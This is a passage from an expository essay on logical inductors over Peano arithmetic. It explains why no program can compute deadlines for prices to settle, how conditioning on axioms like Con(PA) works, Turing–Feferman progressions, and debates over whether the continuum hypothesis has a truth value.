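The trader used to prove Preemptive Learning gets its money back by selling, so the theorem also holds for undecided sentences. It shows that the market adopts its later prices early, whether or not those prices are accurate. If the list repeats Con(PA), however, the theorem adds nothing, because the diagonal price is the current price of Con(PA), which we already know converges.

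### A wrong start of any length

If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, the result is still a logical inductor. This holds whether we change the prices only on day 23, as in the earlier example, or on each of the first trillion days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem *Closure under Finite Perturbations*.

The criterion alone can't give a deadline for prices to settle, so any valid deadline has to depend on the particular inductor. Suppose someone claims that every logical inductor over PA prices "1 + 1 = 2" above 90 cents after day 10¹⁰⁰. We can take any logical inductor and change its price for that sentence to zero on day 10¹⁰⁰ + 1. The result is still a logical inductor, but it violates the claim.

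We also cannot infer anything about where a price will settle from a finite record of prices. In the earlier example, one inductor settled an independent sentence φ at 0.9 and another settled it at 0.1. If we replace the first inductor's prices on the first million days with the second's, the first will still settle φ at 0.9, but the two will have identical prices for those million days.

Someone who can read the programs can see the target of 0.9 in the code. But the convergence proof limits only how many days the price can spend far from this target, not when the last of those days occurs.

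### Why no program can give a deadline for every sentence

Suppose a program could compute, for a particular inductor over PA, a day f(φ, ε) for every sentence φ and margin ε, such that if φ is a theorem, its price stays above 1 − ε after that day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that we could then decide whether PA proves any given sentence.

We run two searches side by side. One looks for a proof of φ. The other looks for a whole number b and a day later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less. If φ is a theorem, only the first search succeeds. If φ is not a theorem, its price settles below 1 dollar by non-dogmatism, so only the second succeeds. For example, if the price settles at 70 cents, b = 10 works because the price eventually stays below 90 cents. Whichever search succeeds shows whether φ is a theorem. But no program can decide this for every sentence, so f can't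 exist.

Another argument doesn't need non-dogmatism, so it covers any computable process with a coherent limit, including Demski's 2012 algorithm. Suppose a program gives us, for each sentence, a day from which its price stays within 25 cents of its settled price. On that day, every theorem is priced at 75 cents or more and every refutable sentence at 25 cents or less. We could then separate the theorems of PA from its refutable sentences by checking whether the price is above 50 cents. These sets are recursively inseparable, so no such program exists. The same argument shows that no program can compute the settled prices, even to within 25 cents.

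Both arguments rely on sentences that PA decides. The following extension, which is not in the paper, shows that no deadline works for all undecided sentences either, even though there is no proof to wait for.

For any sentence φ, let φ* be the sentence "φ is true if and only if PA is consistent". If PA proves φ, then φ* is equivalent to Con(PA) and settles at 70 cents in the running example. If PA refutes φ, then φ* is equivalent to the negation of Con(PA) and settles at 30 cents. PA leaves φ* undecided in both cases. Suppose a program gives a day for every sentence, and the price of each undecided sentence stays within 10 cents of its settled value from its day on. We could again separate theorems from refutable sentences by looking up the price of φ* on its day.

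If an inductor settles Con(PA) at exactly 50 cents, we can replace Con(PA) with another independent sentence, because every logical inductor over PA settles some independent sentences at other prices. For example, the sentences "the program prints a string of exactly n bits" from the discussion of calibration have settled prices that are positive but tend to zero as n grows.

Let φ be "the Ack(10, 10)th digit of π is even". PA will never decide φ*, but will eventually decide φ. As long as nobody can predict the digit, a sensible price for φ* is about 50 cents, halfway between 70 and 30. The price may stay there for longer than the age of the universe and then move by 20 cents when the digit becomes known. So the price of an undecided sentence may not settle until another sentence is decided, and a long period without movement doesn't show that it has settled.

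Let S(k) be the last day on which any sentence of at most k symbols is more than 25 cents away from its settled price. There are only finitely many such sentences for each k, so S(k) is finite. But for any computable function f(k), such as Ack(k, k), S(k) is greater than f(k) for infinitely many k. Otherwise, we could correct f's finitely many wrong values and get a computable deadline for every sentence. S grows much like B(n), the longest running time of any halting program of at most n symbols.

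A program also cannot always recognise that a price has settled. Suppose it could determine, for any sentence and day, whether the price will stay within 10 cents of its current value forever. We could then check one day after another until the answer was yes, which must happen because the price converges. This would again let us compute a deadline for every sentence, which is impossible. If we keep waiting, we will eventually see any large move that is still to come, but we may never be able to confirm that a price has settled.

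For each sentence, some program prints the correct deadline, but no one method finds the deadlines of all sentences.

This doesn't conflict with Provability Induction. An efficient program can list all the theorems of PA in the order in which it finds their proofs, and for every n above some N, the nth theorem on this list costs nearly 1 dollar on day n. To get a deadline for a given theorem from this, we would have to know N and the theorem's place on the list, which depends on how long its proof takes to find. No program can compute N for every efficient list of theorems, because applying such a program to lists that repeat a single theorem would give us the forbidden function f.

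### How much computation each day takes

How long settling takes depends on the work needed to compute each day's prices as well as on the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A better algorithm might be faster, but no logical inductor over PA can run in polynomial time.

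This follows from the self-referential sentences in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, where φₙ is the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If a program could compute this price in time polynomial in n, then so could a trader, before placing its order for the day. If the price is below 50 cents, φₙ is true and the trader buys one share. Otherwise φₙ is false and the trader sells one share. Either way, it makes at least 50 cents. The trader waits for the deductive process to decide each sentence before trading again, so it never risks more than 50 cents and therefore exploits the market.

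The requirement that traders respond continuously to prices doesn't prevent this. The trader has already computed the price, so its strategy is a fixed order to buy or sell one share, which is continuous. To avoid exploitation, the inductor has to spend more time computing its prices than any polynomial-time trader can.

An inductor that withstands traders with more computing time can price some sentences correctly much earlier, as the second market in that post does with the φₙ. Waiting has a similar effect. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* considers the prices of an ordinary logical inductor on the days numbered 2^(2ⁿ):

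4, 16, 256, 65,536, 4,294,967,296, …

If we renumber the selected days, 2^(2ⁿ), as days 1, 2, 3, …, and renumber the deductive process in the same way, even exponential-time traders cannot exploit the resulting market. Suppose one could. Then another trader could place the same orders in the original market on the selected days and do nothing on the others. It could compute those orders in time polynomial in the original day number, because 2^(2ⁿ) grows faster than any exponential function of n. It would therefore exploit the original market, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

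The phrase "by day n" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time or work. We can make a slow learner seem to need far fewer days by keeping only a few widely spaced days, although the computations are the same.

### Posting the settled prices from the first day

Even if someone obtained the settled prices by a method no program could carry out, posting them unchanged every day would not satisfy the logical induction criterion. The forum author Diffractor proves this in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* with a trader that spends one dollar a day on shares in bit strings, some at extremely low prices, and sells them the next day.

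This works only while prices stay fixed, because the trader can then always sell at the price it paid. At a tenth of a cent per share, a dollar buys 1,000 shares. If the price then falls by a twentieth of a cent, the trader loses 50 cents. Price changes that hardly matter for the accuracy of a probability can therefore ruin a trader that holds enough shares.

The prices of a logical inductor never all stop changing. Suppose they did stop on day 1,000. We could then replace the prices on the first 999 days with the final ones, and by Closure under Finite Perturbations the resulting constant prices would also form a logical inductor, which Diffractor's result rules out. Each price converges, but there are infinitely many days on which at least one of them changes.

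The argument doesn't require free symbols like b₁. For PA, Diffractor suggests using strings of answers to successive consistency questions, with 1 for "consistent" and 0 for "inconsistent". The first question is whether PA is consistent. Each later question is whether PA is still consistent with all the previous answers added as axioms.

A comment below the post points out that some of these strings are impossible. Diffractor's example, 010, is one of them. Its first digit means that PA is inconsistent, and its second means that PA with an additional axiom is consistent. These can't both be true. The comment proposes using self-referential sentences instead. The sentences θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … from the discussion of calibration would work, because PA can't refute any finite pattern of truth values for them.

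Diffractor divides the proofs about logical inductors into two groups. In the first, which includes the convergence proof, a trader profits in every plausible world. In the second, which includes the proof of non-dogmatism, a trader buys something very cheap and profits greatly in some plausible world. The trader against constant prices belongs to the second group, which is where Diffractor sees the flaw in the criterion.

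To find a world where this trader's wealth has no upper limit, we can start with an empty string and repeatedly add whichever next bit has the lower price, so the string's price at least halves with every bit. No program can list the bits of this world, because uniform non-dogmatism would then keep the settled price of every initial segment above some fixed ε > 0. Even in this world, the trader is usually down a dollar and only occasionally has a large paper profit. It is doubtful whether a reasoner should have to guard against such a trader.

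Demski describes the result as puzzling but far from damning. In unpublished work, he has a weaker criterion that some constant prices can satisfy, and he credits Eisenstat with most of the proof. Roughly, a trader exploits the market under this criterion only if it actually makes the money, not if its wealth would be enormous only in a succession of less and less probable worlds.

Demski says the weaker criterion is equivalent to the original one for computable prices, but warns that this is only a rough statement of the theorem. He also describes the equivalence in terms of methods that must work for every deductive process. Constant prices can suit one process, but choosing them in advance amounts to knowing what that process will eventually reveal.

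If this is correct, Diffractor's result makes no difference to any inductor that a program can run. But this is hard to check without a published definition or proof. In particular, the weaker criterion would have to handle the trader that spends less and less on longer and longer conjunctions. The comment below Diffractor's post uses this trader to argue against one of the proposed repairs.

### What an inductor expects its settled prices to be

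A logical inductor over PA can't compute its settled prices, but it can assign probabilities to sentences about them, such as "the settled price of φ is above 60 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues use such probabilities to define expected values. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the expected value on day n is

Eₙ(X) = (Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")) / n.

For example, if the market prices "X is 0.7" at 1, it prices about 70 per cent of these sentences at 1 and the rest at 0, so the average price is about 0.7.

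Logical inductors learn to trust their own future prices. One might expect this to extend to their settled prices, so that the expected settled price of φ approaches its current price. But the settled price is not computable, so this doesn't happen by default. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asks whether there is a logical inductor over PA with the following properties for every sentence φ:

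- PA proves that P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1.
- Eₙ(P∞(φ)) − Pₙ(φ) tends to 0.

The first property alone is easy to obtain. We can add a rule to LIA that sets all prices to zero forever if the deductive process ever produces a contradiction. PA is consistent, so the rule never takes effect, but it lets PA prove that the settled prices exist. If PA is consistent, they exist by the usual convergence proof, and if it is inconsistent, they are all zero.

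Garrabrant shows that this inductor lacks the second property. The price of any trivially true sentence tends to 1 dollar, but PA proves that its settled price is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if PA is inconsistent. The expected settled price therefore tends to the probability of Con(PA), which is 0.7 in the running example, rather than to 1.

A reply below the question suggests a less drastic rule. If the deductive process ever found a contradiction, it would stop listing theorems of PA and instead add, each day, the first sentence propositionally consistent with those it had kept. PA could then prove that the prices belong to a logical inductor over some consistent theory, even without proving that the theory is PA. But the reply's author later found a false step in the argument for the second property and concluded that the construction seemed broken.

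Let f(n) be a day after day n that a program can compute, within the limits on waiting times used in the calibration theorems. The same author sketches a proof that the expected price of φ on day f(n), conditional on Con(PA), still approaches the price on day n as n grows. If this is right, assuming that PA is consistent would eventually make almost no difference to the price expected on day f(n), although in Garrabrant's example it raises the expected settled price from 70 cents to a dollar.

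## Adding axioms, and whether there is a truth to be calibrated to

Traders can't correct a wrong price for Con(PA) because no theorem of PA decides the sentence. The most direct remedy is to add an axiom that decides it. An inductor over the stronger theory then gets feedback on Con(PA) and on every other sentence the new axiom settles. Conditioning an existing inductor on the axiom produces an inductor over the stronger theory.

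### Conditioning on an axiom

The conditional price of φ given a sentence α is the usual ratio:

Pₙ(φ | α) = Pₙ(φ and α) / Pₙ(α).

Garrabrant and colleagues cap this ratio at 1 because early prices can be incoherent. If "φ and α" costs 12 cents on day 17 and α costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 12.

Their theorem *Closure Under Conditioning* states that if P is a logical inductor over Γ, its prices conditional on α form a logical inductor over Γ with α as an extra axiom. This also holds for a list of axioms α₁, α₂, α₃, … that an efficient program can generate, if the prices on day n are conditional on the first n axioms.

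The proof translates trades in the conditional market into trades in the original one. Suppose that "φ and α" costs 35 cents and α costs 70, so that φ costs 50 cents given α. A trader in the original market buys one share of "φ and α" for 35 cents and sells half a share of α for the same amount, so it spends nothing overall. If α is false, both holdings are worthless and the trader loses nothing. If α is true, the trader gains 50 cents when φ is true and loses 50 cents when φ is false, as if it had bought φ for 50 cents. So if some trader could exploit the conditional prices, a second trader could copy its trades in this way and exploit the original prices.

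With a list of axioms, a plausible world may satisfy the first 99 and violate the hundredth. In that world, the contracts from day 100 onwards are worth nothing, and the earlier ones are worth what the first trader's holdings were worth on day 99, when the world still satisfied every axiom in use. The second trader's losses are therefore limited too.

All the theorems about logical inductors, including those about calibration, now apply to the conditional prices, with the stronger theory in place of Γ. "Decidable" then means decidable by that theory, and Thm(φ) is 1 if that theory proves φ.

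In the earlier example, A is Con(PA) and B states that PA remains consistent when A is added as an axiom. The invented weights were 0.6 for completions containing both sentences, 0.1 for those containing only A and 0.3 for those containing neither. Search is the program that looks for a contradiction in PA and halts if it finds one.

| Sentence | Settled price over PA | Given A | Given "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|
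| A | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Search halts | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |

Both conditional markets are logical inductors over consistent theories. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it remains consistent when "PA is inconsistent" is added as an axiom. The extended theory proves that Search halts, but it can't prove any specific bound on the number of steps. So when the inductor is conditioned on "not A", its price for "Search halts" tends to 1, but for any computable function f, its price on day n for "Search halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0. Search never halts, and no finite run of it could refute the prediction that it eventually will.

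The two conditional inductors can disagree about whole sequences, such as the earlier list of false sentences "PAₖ is inconsistent", where PA₀ is PA and each PAₖ₊₁ adds the consistency of PAₖ. If we condition on all the axioms "PA₀ is consistent", "PA₁ is consistent" and so on, the resulting theory refutes every sentence in the list, and the probability of the nth sentence on day n tends to 0. If we instead condition on "PA is inconsistent", the theory proves every sentence, because the first implies the rest, and these probabilities tend to 1. Both inductors are perfectly calibrated in the long run relative to their own theories, but only the first is calibrated relative to truth in the natural numbers.

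A single true axiom can correct infinitely many prices. The sentences θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … are about a self-referential program that prints something only if PA is inconsistent. PA proves this conditional, so PA with Con(PA) refutes every θₙ, and the price of θₙ given Con(PA) tends to the correct value of 0. PA with the negation of Con(PA) implies that the program prints some string, but it doesn't determine any of the string's bits, so every θₙ remains independent.

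Nothing in the market shows which axiom to add, since the settled price of Con(PA) is not evidence for or against it.

### Every arithmetical truth lies on some path

Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, describes Turing's reason for choosing Con(PA) over its negation. Someone who endorses a theory's axioms can extend the theory in a principled way by adding the statement that it is consistent. A logical inductor over PA doesn't take this step by itself.

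Adding Con(PA) to PA isn't enough. The stronger theory can't prove its own consistency, so B is still independent, and its price in the table is 86 cents, not a dollar. The miscalibrated sequences also return. If we rewrite the self-referential program to search the stronger theory's proofs, the new sentences about its output are again all false, but their prices stay above some fixed positive number.

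Turing proposed repeating the step indefinitely. The sequence starts with a theory T₀, such as PA, and each theory Tₖ₊₁ adds to Tₖ the statement that Tₖ is consistent. Stage ω comes after all the finite stages and combines their axioms. Stage ω + 1 adds the statement that this combined theory is consistent, and the process continues. Turing proved in 1939 that every true universal claim is provable at stage ω + 1, if one chooses a suitable way of describing the stages.

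The proof uses a trick, so this result is less useful than it sounds for deciding such questions, from Con(PA) to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trick is easiest to see for a single theory. A program can list the axioms of PA one at a time, checking Goldbach's conjecture for one more even number before each axiom and adding "0 = 1" to the list if it ever finds a counterexample. If the conjecture is true, the program lists exactly the axioms of PA. If the conjecture is false, the list is inconsistent, and PA proves this implication. PA with the added axiom "this program's list is consistent" therefore proves Goldbach's conjecture.

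The new axiom is just the consistency of PA under an odd description, but nobody can know the description fits PA without already knowing the conjecture is true. Walsh reports that Turing saw this and wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value."

The prices of a logical inductor reflect the same circularity. PA proves that the new axiom is equivalent to "Goldbach's conjecture is true and PA is consistent", so the axiom can't settle at a higher price than the conjecture. Conditioning on the axiom raises the conjecture's price to a dollar, but if the conjecture settles at 40 cents, the axiom settles at 40 cents or less.

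Solomon Feferman extended Turing's result in 1962 from universal claims to all true sentences of arithmetic. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give new proofs and explain which principle each stage has to add. Turing had also considered *local reflection*, which adds the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Consistency is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". He conjectured that repeated local reflection would reach every arithmetical truth, but Feferman refuted this. Feferman's theorem uses *uniform reflection*, which for every property φ adds the axiom

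for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Uniform reflection turns a proof that every instance is provable into a proof of the general claim. For example, PA can prove that for every x, PA proves "no PA proof of a contradiction has x or fewer symbols". PA can't derive Con(PA) from this, but with uniform reflection Con(PA) follows immediately. Gaifman's condition is a similar requirement for probabilities. If every instance has probability 1, the general claim should too.

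Feferman's paths were very long. Pakhomov and colleagues shorten them and show how long a path must be for sentences with a given number of alternating quantifiers. If one may use any computable ordering of the stages that PA can verify to be a linear order, ω + 1 stages are enough for every true Π₂ sentence, such as the twin prime conjecture if it is true, but ω stages are not enough for some of them. They consider such a general bound a negative result, because it means that the length of the shortest path doesn't measure how strong a sentence is; the difficulty lies in choosing how to describe the stages.

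No single computable path reaches every true universal claim. Such a path produces a theory whose axioms a program can list. If this theory were consistent and proved every true universal claim, it would prove its own consistency, which is itself such a claim, contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A simple program can take any universal claim and return a path that proves it. The Goldbach construction works for all such claims, including false ones, for which it returns an inconsistent list and a false axiom. No program can tell the good paths from the bad, because such a program could decide which universal claims are true and so solve the halting problem. An inductor that follows one computable path becomes calibrated on more sentences, but it has to be given the path, and some sentences always remain independent.

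### Whether arithmetic has a fact to match

Who chooses the axioms matters only if some choices are wrong, and on the usual view of arithmetic, some are. Con(PA) describes what would happen if Search ran without limit, and Search would either eventually halt or run forever. On this view, an inductor that settles Con(PA) at 10 cents is badly wrong, even though no proof in PA will show it. Likewise, an inductor that prices every θₙ above some fixed ε makes an error infinitely many times. This is still an error even though it is partly unavoidable, since no computable process with coherent limits can become certain of every true universal claim.

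Some evidence for the usual view comes from the theories that mathematicians use. One theory is at least as strong as another in *consistency strength* if its consistency implies the other's. Logicians can construct pairs of theories that can't be compared in this way, but Walsh describes a well-known empirical pattern in which "natural" theories, meaning those that arise in practice, can always be ranked by strength. They range from weak fragments of arithmetic to strong extensions of set theory. Some of them contradict each other about sets, but Walsh quotes the set theorist John Steel's observation that they don't diverge about arithmetic, since of any two, one proves every arithmetical sentence that the other proves.

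If independent sentences of arithmetic had no truth value, it would be surprising for people with different conceptions of mathematics to keep adding axioms that settle them in compatible ways. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" would be an exception, but nobody proposes it as a description of the natural numbers.

The philosopher Penelope Maddy recommends choosing axioms that maximise *interpretability strength*, a measure that agrees with consistency strength for a large range of theories. Adding Con(PA) to PA gives a stronger theory, while adding its negation doesn't, so the rule favours Con(PA). It can't serve as a general procedure, because for some artificial sentences both the sentence and its negation add strength, and following the rule for both would produce a contradiction. One has to restrict it to natural theories.

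The weak point is that nobody has defined "natural" mathematically. Walsh allows that the pattern might be an illusion caused by too few examples. There may also be a selection effect, since logicians probably wouldn't call a theory natural if it proved that PA is inconsistent. But the case for a fact about Search doesn't depend on the pattern. Anyone who denies there is such a fact has to explain what is indefinite about whether a particular program halts.

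### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis (CH) states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the natural numbers or the real numbers. Gödel showed in the 1930s that ZFC can't refute CH, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC can't prove it (both results assume that ZFC is consistent). A logical inductor over ZFC therefore settles on a probability for CH strictly between 0 and 1, and for any rational probability in that range, some inductor settles there.

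CH differs from Con(PA) because adding either CH or its negation to ZFC leaves the consistency strength unchanged, so Maddy's rule gives no verdict. Both extensions also prove the same arithmetical sentences as ZFC. If we condition one inductor on CH and another on its negation, they agree in the limit on every arithmetical sentence that either theory decides. Neither has to assign high probability to the claim that a program halts when it never does.

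According to Steel, natural theories above a certain strength agree on statements that quantify over individual real numbers, as well as on arithmetic. This agreement does not extend to CH, which is one level higher because it is about arbitrary sets of reals. Some well-studied axioms imply CH, and others refute it.

Gödel held that CH is nevertheless true or false. In his view, the axioms describe a definite realm of sets and don't settle CH only because the description is incomplete. He thought we might come to accept a new axiom because it makes explicit what we already mean by "set", or because it has many fruitful consequences, much as physicists accept a hypothesis. He suspected that CH was false. W. Hugh Woodin has searched for such axioms. Around 2000 he argued for axioms that would make CH false, and he later developed a programme around a different axiom that would make it true.

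If Gödel and Woodin are right that there is an answer, a probability for CH is an estimate of an unknown fact, and if two inductors settle at 0.1 and 0.9, one is much closer to the truth than the other. A set theorist could reasonably change this probability after learning what a proposed axiom implies, as Woodin's change of direction illustrates. The logical induction criterion doesn't require an inductor's price to respond in the same way, and it doesn't reward traders for finding an axiom fruitful. If mathematicians came to accept an axiom that decides CH, we could condition on it, and the price would go to 1 or 0. That single result would still be little evidence about calibration. To assess calibration, we would need many set-theoretic questions that new axioms had settled.

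Feferman, whose theorem covers all arithmetical truths, thought the natural numbers were definite enough for every arithmetical sentence to have a truth value. But he thought CH had no definite answer, because it relies on the idea of an *arbitrary* set of real numbers, which he considered too vague. If he was right, a settled price of 0.7 for CH would be neither accurate nor inaccurate, like a price for the free symbol b₁. Conditional prices would still make sense, because whether a sentence follows from CH is a definite question about proofs.

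Feferman's view also raises a problem for the market itself. He proposed restricting classical logic to definite domains, so that one could not simply assume "CH or not CH". Every plausible world assigns CH one of two truth values, so a logical inductor's prices for CH and its negation always approach a total of 1 dollar. This pricing presupposes that exactly one of the two shares would pay.

Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many legitimate concepts of set, each with its own universe of sets, and that CH is true in some of these universes and false in others. Cohen's method of forcing shows in detail how to get from a universe where CH is true to one where it is false, and vice versa. Hamkins considers this knowledge the answer to the continuum question and thinks it is a mistake to look for a single verdict.

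The universes in the multiverse have no weights, so a price of 0.7 for CH can't be read as the share of universes in which CH holds. The weights in P∞ come from the inductor, and another inductor over ZFC has different ones. On the multiverse view, we should ask for calibration only relative to a theory or a universe, and conditioning provides this.

Hamkins extends his multiverse view to arithmetic. He suggests that even the natural numbers of one universe may look non-standard from another, so there may be no absolute standard model. If so, the frequency of truth among the θₙ is 0 only relative to some universes, and an inductor's positive prices for the θₙ are not errors in any absolute sense. One can accept pluralism about CH without accepting this much more radical claim about arithmetic.

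### Trusting one's later prices

We can also judge an inductor by standards that don't involve truth. One is coherence, which requires the prices of related sentences to fit together, whether or not the sentences have truth values. Another is that a reasoner shouldn't expect its own probabilities to move in a particular direction. If it expects to think tomorrow that CH is 80 per cent likely, it should think so today.

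Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of this called *No Expected Net Update*. Let f(n) again be a computable day after day n. For any efficiently generated sequence of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) − Eₙ(the price of φₙ on day f(n))

tends to zero as n grows. Here Eₙ is the inductor's expected value on day n.

Suppose φ costs 70 cents today, but a claim that pays φ's price on day f(n), in dollars, costs 60 cents. A trader can sell a share of φ and buy the claim, which leaves it with 10 cents. On day f(n), the claim pays exactly what a share of φ then costs, so the trader can use the payout to buy back the share and keep the 10 cents.

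This argument holds even if φ is never decided, as with Con(PA) or CH. The price of φ on day f(n) is the result of a finite computation, so the theory decides what that price is. An inductor therefore gets plenty of feedback on its own later prices for an independent sentence, though none on whether the sentence is true.

The *Self-Trust* theorem guarantees, roughly, that conditional on its price for φ on a later day f(n) being above p, the inductor's probability for φ is at least p. For example, if it assigns a 25 per cent chance to the later price being above 90 cents, it must assign a probability of at least about 22.5 per cent to φ being true and the later price being above 90 cents.

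The exact theorem must allow for sentences about their own prices. Let φ be the sentence "the price of φ on day f(n) is below 50 cents". Given that the price will be 50 cents or more, φ is false, so its conditional probability should be 0, not 50 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises continuously from 0 to 1 just above p. The inductor trusts its later price when that price is only approximately known, but can still recognise that an exact price would make the sentence false.

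The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a general view of rational belief along these lines, which he called *radical probabilism*. On the more familiar Bayesian view, every rational change of opinion comes from conditioning on something the reasoner has become certain of. Jeffrey dropped this requirement, so someone may move from 60 to 80 per cent without being able to name any proposition they learned for certain. Their opinions must still be coherent at each time, and they must not expect the change in advance. Logical inductors fit this description in the long run, since further computation alone can move their prices.

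These standards are attractive because they apply to every sentence in the same way. We don't have to settle the dispute between Gödel, Feferman and Hamkins before asking whether a probability for CH is reasonable. The standards also rule out many patterns of belief. For example, a reasoner that raised its probability for CH every spring and lowered it every autumn would violate them, because it could predict the changes. A reasoner can also test these standards against its own record, which it can't do with a comparison to the standard model.

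But a self-consistent reasoner can be consistently wrong. Suppose two inductors over PA settle an independent sentence φ at 0.9 and 0.1. Each is coherent in the limit and learns to predict its own later probabilities, but neither has any reason to trust the other's. If φ is true in the standard model, the second inductor's probability stays 0.9 too low, and the inductor continues to trust its own later probabilities. The inductor conditioned on "PA is inconsistent" is a worse case, because it passes the same tests while being certain that Search will halt.

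Someone who accepts only these internal standards could reply that calling the second inductor wrong relies on a further belief about φ, which we would have to argue for. That is true, but we can argue for a sentence such as Con(PA), for example with Turing's point that anyone who endorses the axioms of PA has reason to endorse their consistency. Self-trust can't replace these arguments, since an inductor that ignores them trusts itself just as much. The reply is much stronger for b₁, and for CH if Feferman is right, because in those cases the sentence has no truth value for its probability to match.
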